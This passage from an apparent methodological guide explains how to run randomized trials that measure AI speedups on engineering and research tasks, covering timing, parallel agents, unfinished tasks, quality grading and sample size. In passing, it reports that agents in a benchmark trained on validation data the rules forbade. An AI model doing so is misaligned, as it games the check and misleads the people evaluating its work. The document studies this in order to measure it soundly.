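5. Let engineers object to a task only for an allowed reason, such as an urgent deadline. Draw any replacement from the same stratum.
6. Only then assign each task to treatment or control.
7. Log every task that drops out, with its stratum, its forecast, the reason and whether it dropped out before or after assignment.

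The log should count hours as well as tasks, because the number of excluded tasks alone can understate how much they could change the result. Suppose engineers exclude 12 of 100 sampled tasks, but those tasks are long and account for 30% of the weighted hours. If the trial finds a 2x speedup on the rest, the speedup across the whole sample would be 1.54x if AI gave no help on the excluded tasks and 2.63x if it made them ten times as fast.

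## How long should a trial last, and how is time counted?

A trial can only detect effects that appear before it ends, so its length affects which speedup it measures. An engineer can fix a bug in an afternoon, but may need weeks to get good at using a new coding agent and months to learn whether an experiment was worth running.

| Length | Published example | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
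|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Google's trial, about two hours per person | Speedup on routine engineering | Learning, and problems that appear later |
| Weeks | Early-2025 trial, about 30 hours of work per developer | Early learning, and time spent on review | Whether the work led anywhere |
| Months | Microsoft's Copilot trial, about seven months | Changes in what people work on, and delayed bugs | The effect of a single model, if a new one arrives midway |

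Short trials can miss problems as well as benefits. *Vibe Coding* describes records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers still showed gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. This wasn't a randomized trial, so AI may not have caused all of these increases. But a two-hour trial would have missed incidents that happened weeks later.

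A company can keep the trial short and follow up on the results for much longer. Suppose engineers with AI run 12 experiments in four weeks, while a similar group without it runs 6. Six months later, the company has adopted ideas from three experiments in each group, so AI doubled the number of experiments but not the number of useful ones. With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise, but the follow-up causes little disruption because everyone returned to their normal work after four weeks.

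Four to six weeks is probably a good compromise for a first trial. It gives people time to learn, and it is short compared with the roughly four months between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

### Learning curves and novelty effects

People usually get faster with a tool as they practise, so a trial that ends too early can underestimate the speedup. A *novelty effect*, a temporary change in behaviour because something is new, can bias the result in either direction. An engineer may work unusually hard in her first week with a new agent, or waste hours trying it on unsuitable tasks. In the early-2025 trial, several developers told Becker and colleagues that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive.

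If the company randomly assigns tasks to both conditions every week, it can estimate a separate speedup for each week. Suppose AI gives a speedup of 1.1x in week 1, 1.3x in week 2, and 1.5x in weeks 3 and 4. With equal amounts of work each week, the overall speedup is 1.33x, but 1.5x is a better estimate of what practised users gain. The company should decide in advance which weeks count as practice, because the weekly estimates will be noisy and it could otherwise pick the weeks that give the answer it wants.

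### The dispute over learning in the early-2025 trial

The software engineer Simon Willison suspected that the early-2025 trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve for AI tools was. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* highlighted the only developer then known to have used Cursor for over 50 hours, and put that developer's speedup at 38%. Becker and colleagues' own estimate was lower, and the other developer with that much experience was slower with AI.

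A commenter on *On METR's AI Coding RCT* defended the trial by noting that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end. This is weak evidence, since the same developers misjudged whether AI was speeding them up. The commenter also noted that the expert forecasters predicted large speedups even though they had been told that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor before (the true figure was 44%). If Cursor does have a steep learning curve, the experts didn't expect it.

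Becker and colleagues also checked for learning directly by leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks each developer worked on. The slowdown stayed about the same. However, most developers did few tasks, so leaving out eight apiece would keep only 29 of the 136 AI-allowed tasks, from nine people, judging by the number each completed.

The data therefore show little sign of rapid learning in the first few dozen hours, but they can't show what happens after hundreds. One participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, found a slowdown with early-2025 models quite plausible but stressed that the result was specific to that time. Researchers at an AI company have probably used agents for hundreds of hours already, so the company mostly needs to know how quickly its researchers adapt to a new model.

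### Losing the ability to work without AI

Long experience with AI can also make people slower without it. Suppose a task takes an engineer 4 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. After a year of relying on AI, she needs 5 hours to do it by hand. A trial would then measure a speedup of 2.5x instead of 2x, even though she is no faster with AI.

The 2.5x figure correctly describes how much she would slow down if the company switched off the AI tomorrow. If the company wants to know how much faster she works than she would have if AI had never arrived, the answer is closer to 2x. A few days of practice without AI before the trial would help if she is only rusty, but they can't give her knowledge of a codebase that agents wrote while she was doing something else. The company could also time its engineers on a fixed set of tasks without AI now, so that it can later check whether they have become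 slower.

### Switching between conditions

When the same person works both with and without AI, work done under one condition can affect results under the other. For example, an engineer may reuse an AI-written script in a later task that she does without AI, which makes AI look less helpful than it is. Randomizing the order doesn't remove this bias, because working without AI first doesn't give her an equal advantage in later tasks with AI.

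The usual remedy is a *washout period*, a gap between conditions whose results are left out of the analysis. In a drug trial, it gives the first drug time to leave the body. In an AI trial, it gives engineers time to finish agent runs and get used to working by hand again. But a washout period doesn't remove the scripts the AI wrote or what an engineer learned from it about an unfamiliar library. The company could hide the scripts during the control condition, but the engineer would still know more about the library than she did before using the AI.

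Washout also uses up time. If the company discards data from the first three working days after each switch, it loses 30% of a two-week period and 60% of a one-week period. Longer periods lose a smaller share but allow fewer switches. The company can also compare the groups using only the first period, before anyone has switched. This avoids carry-over, but it compares different people, so the estimate is much less precise.

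### Three ways to count time

*Active human time* is the time a person spends working on a task. *Elapsed time* runs from the start of a task to its end, including any waiting. *Agent running time* is the total time that agents spend working, so two agents that each run for an hour count as two hours.

The early-2025 trial measured active human time, so if a developer waited three days for a review and then spent 20 minutes on changes, only the 20 minutes counted.

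Active and elapsed time are often similar when one person works by hand, but they differ when she uses several agents at once. Suppose a researcher has four tasks that would each take her 3 hours by hand. At nine o'clock she gives each task to a separate agent. Each agent runs for 2 hours and needs half an hour of her attention for instructions, questions and checking. She submits all four results at noon.

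| Measure | By hand | With four agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active human time | 12 hours | 2 hours | 6x |
| Elapsed time for all four tasks | 12 hours | 3 hours | 4x |
| Agent running time, compared with human time by hand | 12 hours | 8 hours | 1.5x |

The 6x is the task speedup in active time. It reflects her gain if she used the spare hour for other work. If she spent that hour waiting, 4x is more accurate. The 1.5x only means that one agent works somewhat faster than she does. Agent running time is useful for calculating what the agents cost, but it is a poor measure of how much time they save her.

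A log of each task's start and finish times would produce a fourth result. Every task was open from nine until noon, so each appears to have taken 3 hours, the same as by hand. The log would show no speedup, even though she finished a day and a half of work in a morning.

The company should report both active and elapsed time, because elapsed time matters when the next step depends on the result. Suppose an experiment takes 4 hours of human preparation and analysis and 20 hours of computing. If AI cuts the human work to 1 hour, the speedup in active time is 4x, but elapsed time falls only from 24 hours to 21, a speedup of 1.14x.

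### Why parallel agents make single tasks hard to time

The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's autumn 2026 figures, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or 45.6 hours, per researcher per day. If all of that time fell within an eight-hour day, an average of 5.7 agents would be running at once. Spread over 24 hours, the average would be 1.9. More than two-thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once.

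These figures don't show how many tasks the researchers were working on at once. The daily peaks OpenAI published in September include subagents, which are agents launched by other agents. A researcher with four agents running may therefore have made only one request, and her active time on it would be fairly easy to measure. If she made four separate requests, she has to divide her attention among them and may not remember afterwards how she divided it.

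For the same reason, METR (2026) considers the times reported in its follow-up trial unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. Suppose a developer writes documentation for an hour while an agent fixes a bug. If she counts the hour towards both tasks, her records show two hours of work for one hour of her time, and AI looks slower than it is.

The problem may be less severe outside AI companies. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of Claude Code users ran only one or two agents at a time. But its data covered only Claude Code, so it would not include any agents they ran in other tools.

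### Ways to measure parallel work

Screen recordings can show what a person was doing from moment to moment. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings in steps of about 10 seconds, which took a lot of work. They kept 74 of the 128 labelled recordings for their detailed analysis, after removing those that were broken, showed cheating, or differed from the reported time by more than 20%. Recordings are also less informative when a researcher uses several agents, because the researcher may look at one agent's output while thinking about another's.

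Activity logs take less work to collect, since agents already record when they receive each message. The software METR used to analyse its staff's coding-agent transcripts calculates how long a person was active, adjusting for overlapping sessions. But logs don't show how long someone spent reading or thinking away from the agent. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the researcher treats the resulting time savings as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

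A trial could instead require people to do one task at a time. This would make timing easy but remove much of the speedup from agents. Suppose the researcher with four tasks had to finish each before starting the next, and each took 2.25 hours from start to finish. All four would take 9 hours, and her elapsed-time speedup would fall from 4x to 1.33x.

Measuring a whole day's or week's output avoids having to divide a researcher's time among tasks. Epoch AI did something similar with OpenAI's public Codex repository. For each merged pull request, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce the change without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's output would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. Errors in dividing up an ordinary working day can't explain this, but estimates that are too high could. The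 analysis also wasn't a randomized comparison.

A company could randomly choose which weeks to allow AI and have each engineer work down a list of tasks that she ordered and forecast in advance. If she completes 60 forecast hours of work in a week with AI and 30 in a week without it, the ratio is 2x. The fixed order stops her from saving easy tasks for one condition. But twelve weeks give only twelve measurements, and tasks left half done on Friday make the comparison less accurate.

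For people who run many agents, it is probably better to randomize small batches of tasks. The researcher would group her tasks in fours, and a coin flip would then assign each batch to a condition. She would record active and elapsed time for the whole batch. She could still run agents in parallel, and the company would get several measurements a week. But one very slow task can delay a whole batch, so the tasks in each batch should have similar forecasts.

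### Counting unfinished tasks

Some tasks will still be unfinished when the trial ends. Their times are *censored*, which means the company knows only a minimum for each. If an engineer has spent 8 hours on a task without finishing, the task takes her more than 8 hours.

Dropping these tasks biases the result because long tasks are the least likely to finish. Suppose each condition has ten tasks, with a limit of 8 hours per task:

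- With AI, all ten finish, in 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 hours.
- Without AI, six finish, in 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 hours. The other four reach the limit.

| Treatment of the four unfinished tasks | Average or median without AI | Average or median with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 5 hours (average) | 4 hours | 1.25x |
| Count each as 8 hours | 6.2 hours (average) | 4 hours | 1.55x |
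| Compare medians | 6.5 hours (median) | 4 hours | 1.63x |
| Assume a constant chance of finishing each hour | 10.3 hours (average) | 4 hours | 2.58x |

Counting each unfinished task as 8 hours gives a minimum for the speedup in this sample, because all four would have taken longer. Researchers can calculate the median without guessing how much longer, since more than half of the tasks were finished. But the median gives little information about the longest tasks, where AI may help much more or much less than usual.

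The last method divides the total hours spent in a condition by the number of tasks finished. Without AI, engineers spent 30 hours on six finished tasks and 32 hours on unfinished ones, so the estimate is 62 ÷ 6, or about 10.3 hours per task. This is a simple form of *survival analysis*, which statisticians developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive. It makes the crude assumption that an engineer is as likely to finish a task in the first hour as in any later hour of work on it, although finishing a large task in the first hour is unlikely. A company that uses the regression on log time can instead adapt that regression to include unfinished tasks. The model then uses the probability of taking exactly the recorded time for each finished task, and the probability of taking longer than the time already spent for each unfinished one.

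These models assume that the reason a task stopped is unrelated to how much work remained. This is reasonable when the trial reaches its limit, but often false when someone gives up. In the early-2025 trial, developers deliberately dropped 24 issues. Eleven had proved too hard, five were no longer relevant, and another developer had already done three. The company can treat an issue as censored if someone else has done it. An issue that proved too hard probably needed more time than the model would predict, so the company should also calculate bounds, as it would for tasks that people abandon because they can't use AI.

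Developers failed to complete another 13 issues they had committed to, seven without AI and six with it. If nobody starts a task, its time is censored at zero hours, so it adds no information to a survival analysis. To keep such cases rare, the company can give people tasks one batch at a time and require them to start each batch before receiving the next. It should set the same time limit in both conditions, and record the hours spent on each unfinished task and why work stopped.

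## How can differences in quality be measured?

Accurate times can still give the wrong speedup if people do better or worse work with AI. Suppose an engineer takes 4 hours to write a filter for training data without AI and 2 hours with it, a 2x speedup. But the AI-assisted filter discards some good documents, and a colleague later spends 3 hours finding and fixing the fault. Including the repair, the filter took 5 hours with AI, a speedup of 0.8x. Times can also miss an improvement. If the engineer spends 4 hours either way but uses AI to make the filter work in five more languages, the measured speedup is 1x even though her work improved.

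A company therefore needs to measure *quality-adjusted output*, which counts work by its value or by whether it meets a fixed standard. The company can set a quality standard and measure how long the work takes, set a fixed amount of time and measure quality, or measure both and convert quality into time.

### Fixing the standard or the time

If the quality standard is fixed, people work until they meet it. In Google's trial, engineers finished when all the tests passed. In the early-2025 trial, developers put their code through their project's usual review and made the changes the reviewer wanted. The ratio of times is a task speedup only if the standard covers what the company cares about. One engineer may write clean code while another barely meets the standard with code that nobody can maintain, and the difference would not appear in their times. Getting code merged is also a weak standard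 if authors approve their own work, as they usually did in the sample that Hua checked.

When the time is fixed, everyone stops after the same number of hours, as in METR's fixed-task pilot, and graders score their work. This avoids the problem of unfinished tasks, but a difference in scores is hard to interpret as a speedup.

### Converting scores into time

To convert scores into time, the company needs a *progress curve* for each condition, which shows how good the work was at each point in the trial. It can save a copy of everyone's work every half hour and score the copies afterwards. In this invented example, two groups spend eight hours improving a classifier:

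| Hours worked | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 76% |
| 8 | 76% | 80% |

After 8 hours, the group with AI has 80% accuracy and the group without AI has 76%. The group with AI reached 76% after 4 hours, so its speedup to that result is 8 ÷ 4, or 2x. The final scores are close despite this speedup because each further point of accuracy takes longer to gain.

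*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a similar conversion to compare 20 AI models with human experts at designing AI experiments. Each model or expert had up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A separate agent wrote all the code, so that the results would depend on the choice of experiments. For example, a model that needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score that took an expert 40 would have a compute multiplier of 2x. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3x (interval 1.15x to 4.37x).

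The choice of measure changed the trend as well as the size of the effect. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. A company that repeats its trial for each new model could find the same discrepancy, which is another reason to publish the scores as well as the converted speedup.

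The conversion also depends on how the company treats people who get stuck. Jaffe and Sherburn count the weaker run's whole time budget, even if that run stopped improving early. If the group without AI had reached 76% after 6 hours and then made no progress, this rule would still give a speedup of 2x. Comparing the times at which each group first reached 76% would give 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5x. Either rule is defensible, but the company should choose one before the trial.

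The speedup also ignores anything the faster group achieves after passing the slower group's final score. In the table, the rise from 76% to 80% doesn't count. If the group with AI passed 76% in the first half hour, the whole result would depend on one early copy of its work. The company could give the control group more time, so that the two curves overlap for longer.

### Why volume is a poor measure

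Companies already record lines of code and pull requests, so both are easy to count, but AI can increase them without producing more useful work. Kwa found that, among the ten developers in the early-2025 trial who completed issues both with and without AI allowed, pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% interval). The trial's original analysis didn't find a statistically significant difference in code length, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

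Becker and colleagues had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so the extra lines didn't come from extra tasks. The tasks also took 19% longer with AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is that developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines with AI, which works out to about 1.5 times as many lines per hour. A company that measured lines per hour would have mistaken this slowdown for a large speedup.

People also use AI to write code they barely need. Kwa reports that METR staff have built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Most METR staff get less than a 25x speedup on such code. If they choose to write it with AI instead of writing core code by hand, it must be worth at least 1/25 as much as core code for each hour the work would take by hand. This assumes that they spend their time sensibly, rather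 than choosing the AI work because they enjoy it.

Epoch AI estimates how long an engineer would need to reproduce each merged change. This is better than counting lines of code, since a long but simple change can get a low estimate. However, the estimate covers the change as merged, so padding may still raise it. It also leaves out the time spent thinking, which could be a week for a short change.

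### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are automatic checks that participants never see, so neither they nor their agents can tailor the work to them. They take little effort to run but a lot to write. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and implementing each of their eight tasks took 30 hours on average. That much work is reasonable for a fixed task that many people will attempt, but not for a two-hour bug from the backlog.

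Tests can miss much of what makes code good. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on issues from open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. METR reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found that none were fit to merge without changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found a smaller gap with agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

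Given these results, a company can't rely on tests alone to show that the two conditions produced equally good code. The results don't imply that half of AI-assisted work is unacceptable, though, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and an engineer in a trial would fix many of the faults before submitting.

Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the tests in a pull request are often too strict because they were written to check one particular change. A valid solution that takes a different approach may fail them. Before the trial, the company should run each test on several valid solutions, including some written without AI.

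Someone must also check how participants got their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every submission, then confirmed its findings by hand. In a third of the invalid submissions, the model had trained on validation data, which the rules forbade. An engineer's agent might also train on validation data without her noticing.

### Blind expert review

Experts can judge things that tests don't cover, such as whether a colleague could maintain the code or whether an experiment answers its question. In a blind review, the experts don't know which condition the work came from. Someone outside the trial would remove names, commit messages and agent logs, then run all the code through the same automatic formatter.

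Graders may still recognise AI-assisted work from its long comments or stock phrases, and mark it down or trust it too much. After they score each piece, the company can ask them to guess which group it came from. If they are right 80% of the time, the review wasn't really blind. For written reports, an editor could put both groups' work into a common style, but might also correct errors that the graders should have seen.

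Experts also disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A company should therefore have at least two people grade each piece independently. If two graders each spent half an hour on each of 200 tasks, grading would take 200 hours of expert time, so most companies would have to grade a random sample.

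A company can measure how strict its graders are by including work it already knows is good. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that METR did this in the 2026 study by adding known-good human patches to the blind review. If graders accept 70% of the known-good work and 35% of the AI-assisted work, the AI-assisted work is accepted half as often as good work. Its 65% rejection rate alone would make it look worse than that, because the same graders also reject 30% of good work.

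A small review can't establish that quality was equal. Suppose graders score 40 tasks from each condition on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 3.5 without AI and 3.4 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.54 points to a rise of 0.34, so AI might have made the work half a point worse. The company should decide in advance how large a fall it would tolerate, then check whether the interval excludes a fall that large.

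### Review and rework time

Some differences in quality show up as time that other people spend on the work. The early-2025 trial counted the minutes developers spent on changes after review, but not the reviewer's own time. Here is how much that could matter, with invented numbers:

| Work on one code change | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Author writes it | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Reviewer checks it | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
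| Author makes corrections | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 6 hours | 4.5 hours |

The speedup is 1.83x counting only the author's time and 1.33x counting the reviewer's time as well. The company can easily collect these times with a form or an activity log, and they need no conversion because they are already in hours.

A short review doesn't always mean the work is good, because a reviewer may skim a large AI-written change that would take hours to check properly. Reviewers who know which work was AI-assisted may also look harder for mistakes in it. The company could assign reviewers at random and have a second person recheck a sample of the reviewed work. It should also decide whether reviewers may use AI, and apply the same rule to work done with and without AI.

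### Reverts, bugs and later use

Some faults appear only after people have used the code for weeks. The company can search its version history for changes that engineers later reverted, and link bug reports to the changes that caused them. Finding reverts takes almost no time, but tracing a bug can take an engineer hours, and two changes may have caused it together.

Reverts and bug reports are rare, so small experiments measure differences in them imprecisely. Suppose engineers revert 5 of 100 changes made without AI and 8 of 100 made with it. The difference is 3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +10, so AI could have either lowered or raised the revert rate. People also report more bugs in code that is used more. The company should therefore follow both groups' changes for the same length of time and record how often people use them.

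It may take even longer to find out whether research proves useful. *TastyBench* ranks papers by *citation velocity*, the rate at which they gain citations, as a sign of how much they helped other researchers. A company could similarly count how many later experiments build on each result from the trial. But people may reuse a result because it came from a well-known team, or miss a better one because they never heard about it. Delayed measures like these are therefore most useful as a check on the trial's main result.

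### Repeating the experiments

For research tasks, a company can also ask someone else to repeat an experiment to check whether the result holds. Replication matters more if AI lets researchers try more ideas. Suppose a researcher tests changes to a training method that have no real effect, and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of about 1 point. If she tests 3 changes, the best one will appear to help by 0.85 points on average. If AI lets her test 20, the best will appear to help by 1.87 points, so the result she gets with AI may look more impressive but be less reliable.

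Repeating a run with new random seeds would show whether an apparent gain was due to chance, because a chance gain would vanish on average. But each repeat uses about as much compute as the original run, and someone has to spend time running it. The company could repeat a random sample of results from each condition, whether or not they are surprising.

A result can be replicated and still support the wrong conclusion. If the original researchers accidentally trained a model on its test data, a faithful replication will include the same mistake. The person repeating the experiment should therefore work from a written description where possible, and an expert should check the design separately.

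### Whether AI models can grade research

Expert time is expensive, so a company might want an AI model to grade the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least 2 points apart with strong confidence.

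The best model, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. No other model did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 reached 60% only at the maximum reasoning effort, and at low effort it matched the researcher's choice 48% of the time.

The 77% probably overstates how well human graders would do in a trial, because the test leaves out the close calls. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only strongly confident judgments made after discussion. A company can't discard the tasks its graders find difficult, because it would no longer be measuring the whole trial.

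Discussion helped, partly for simple reasons. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But in 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and in 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The exercise took about 90 hours of researchers' time, judging by the time allotted to each session.

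That is only about ten minutes per proposal for each researcher. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE* argued that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models were held back because Fable 5 wrote few tokens and couldn't search the web. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model that disagreed with the researchers wasn't necessarily wrong. Finished work should be easier to grade than proposals, because graders can see the results.

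An inaccurate grader can make a difference in quality look smaller than it is. Suppose AI-assisted work is truly better in 80% of pairs. A grader who picks the better piece 77% of the time would prefer the AI-assisted work in 66% of pairs, and one who is right 60% of the time would prefer it in 56%. Grading more pairs would make these figures more precise, but it wouldn't bring them closer to 80%.

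Models can have biases as well. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs written for the same question. In a speedup trial, a model might also favour AI-assisted work because it resembles the model's own writing. Showing each pair in both orders would deal with the order effect but not with this preference.

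Models may be more useful for finding specific faults. In a project called CRUX, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of credit for AI use, plus computing credits. The agents did all the engineering without human help and produced complete papers. The original papers' authors scored these 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both, finding that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

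The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers throughout the work. These reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. This agreement is encouraging, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. The human graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were bad enough that these possible biases didn't matter, and have released the reviews so others can check.

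For now, a company should probably use models to list possible faults and have experts decide which are real and how serious they are. If it also wants scores from a model, it should first have experts blindly grade a random sample of work from both conditions. A model that overrates all work by half a point barely affects the comparison, but one that overrates only the AI-assisted work by that much could hide a drop in quality.

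## How large must a trial be, and what does it cost?

Every task in a trial takes time to grade, and if AI helps, researchers in the control group take longer than usual on each task because they work without it. A company therefore wants the smallest trial that can answer its question. That size depends on how much task times vary by chance and on how small a difference the company needs to detect.

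### The number of tasks

For a trial that compares average log times, as the early-2025 trial did, the standard formula is:

tasks per condition ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of log time within one condition, after adjusting for forecasts. The difference to detect, δ, is the natural logarithm of the speedup, which is 0.182 for 1.2x and 0.693 for 2x.

The 15.7 comes from two conventional choices. At the *5% level*, a trial of an AI that makes no difference would wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. With *80% power*, a trial of an AI whose effect really is δ would detect it 80% of the time. The derivation has four steps:

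1. With n tasks per condition, each average log time has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. Its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is σ × √(2/n).
2. The result is significant at the 5% level if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. Over many trials, the measured differences would form a bell curve around δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors from zero.
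4. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ δ², or about 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ².

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounded the constant to 16 to make the formula easy to memorize. For 90% power the constant would be 21, so the trial would require a third more tasks.

### How much task times vary

A company won't know σ before its first trial, but it can work out a value from the early-2025 result. The interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, or 0.020 to 0.329 on the log scale. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was 0.079. With 136 tasks in one condition and 110 in the other:

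σ = 0.079 ÷ √(1/136 + 1/110) ≈ 0.62

About two-thirds of tasks would then take between 0.54 and 1.86 times as long as is typical for their forecast.

Other figures from Becker and colleagues fit this value. The midpoint of the interval on the log scale is a 19% increase, which matches their estimate. The developers' forecasts of task times without AI had a standard deviation of 59% of the mean in one condition and 69% in the other. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* notes that this ratio, the coefficient of variation, roughly equals the standard deviation on the log scale. If forecasts explain 35% to 41% of the variation in log times, a leftover σ of 0.62 implies a total of about 0.8. Actual times would then vary somewhat more than forecasts, as expected, since forecasts leave out surprises.

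METR's follow-up trial suggests a higher σ, which is not surprising given its more varied projects and less reliable time reports. Its two intervals, taken together, are about as wide as 800 independent tasks would give with a σ of 0.8. A company could run a pilot to estimate its own σ, but an estimate from 30 tasks could easily be off by a quarter, which would make the required number of tasks wrong by about half.

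### Three cases

With a σ of 0.62, the formula gives these results:

| What the trial should show | True speedup | δ | Tasks per condition | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the work | 1.2x | 0.182 | About 180 | 1.06x to 1.36x |
| AI speeds up the work | 2x | 0.693 | About 13 | 1.24x to 3.22x |
| The speedup is below 2x | 1.8x | 0.105 | About 540 | 1.67x to 1.94x |

In the last case, the trial has to distinguish 1.8x from 2x rather than from 1x, so δ is the logarithm of 2 ÷ 1.8. For very small trials, *Sample size and design for continuous outcomes* recommends the t-distribution, which allows for the error in estimating σ. This raises the 13 to about 14.

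A trial therefore needs far more tasks to show which side of a nearby threshold the speedup falls on than to detect a large speedup. Halving the distance between the true speedup and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. If the true speedup were 1.9x, the company would need about 2,300 tasks per condition to show that it was below 2x.

Results can fall this close to a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That figure describes R&D acceleration, which a trial of single tasks doesn't measure, but such a trial would need about 26,000 tasks per condition to distinguish a 1.97x speedup from a 2x speedup. A company with a result this close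 to a threshold should report that it can't tell whether it has reached it.

### When tasks are not independent

The formula assumes that tasks are *independent*, meaning that one task's time doesn't help predict the chance error in another's. Spillover breaks this assumption, and so does a cluster outage that slows everyone down for a day. Randomizing whole teams also breaks it, and a company that does so has to multiply the number of people by the design effect.

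Even when the company randomizes tasks, having few participants limits what it can learn about its wider staff, because AI helps some people more than others. If τ is the standard deviation of the log speedup across people, and k people each do the same number of tasks, then:

standard error² = 2σ²/n + τ²/k

Suppose τ is 0.3, which means that about two-thirds of engineers have speedups within a factor of 1.35 of the typical one. With 16 engineers, the second term alone gives a standard error of 0.075. The smallest effect the trial could detect with 80% power would be 2.8 × 0.075, or 0.21, which is a speedup of 1.23x. Adding more tasks would not let it detect a speedup of 1.2x. With 60 engineers, it could detect 1.2x with about 280 tasks per condition, or nine or ten per person in total. If the company only wants to know the effect on the people who took part, it can leave out the second term.

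### Ways to need fewer tasks

Forecasts are the easiest way to reduce the number of tasks needed, because making one takes an engineer a minute or two. Without them, σ would be about 0.8, and the trial would need roughly 280 to 310 tasks per condition instead of 180 to detect a 1.2x speedup.

Pairing similar tasks can also reduce the number of tasks required. It multiplies that number by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the log times in a pair, after adjusting for forecasts. With an r of 0.3, the 180 tasks per condition would fall to about 127. But if the engineer matched the tasks by forecast length alone, r may be close to zero.

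**Having each person work under both conditions** mainly reduces the number of people needed. Google's trial measured each engineer once, and the interval Paradis and colleagues found implies a σ of about 0.68. With that σ, detecting a 1.2x speedup would take about 440 engineers. In a within-subject trial, 60 engineers doing six tasks each could supply the 360 tasks in the first case, though the trial would need more tasks to allow for differences between people.

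### What makes a trial larger

If AI makes task times less predictable, the trial needs more tasks. If σ is 0.8 with AI and 0.6 without it, the required number rises by 30%, from about 180 to 236 tasks per condition.

If AI speeds up some types of work more than others, measuring the difference also takes a larger trial. Suppose a company wants to show that AI speeds up coding 1.2 times as much as it speeds up analysis. Each type of work supplies only half of the tasks, and the comparison combines the errors of two estimates, so the trial needs about 730 tasks per condition, four times as many as it would need to detect an overall speedup of 1.2 times. A company that draws tasks from all six phases of research will usually have to accept wide intervals for each phase.

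The value of research is much harder to measure than the time research takes, because a few results may account for most of the value. Suppose one experiment in 50 is worth 100 units and the others are worth 1 unit each. The average is about 3 units and the standard deviation is about 14. To detect a 20% rise in average value, a company would need about 8,500 experiments per condition, assuming the spread stays the same. This is a good reason to use time as the main outcome of a short trial, although time doesn't show whether AI helps people make the rare, valuable discoveries.

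### What one trial costs

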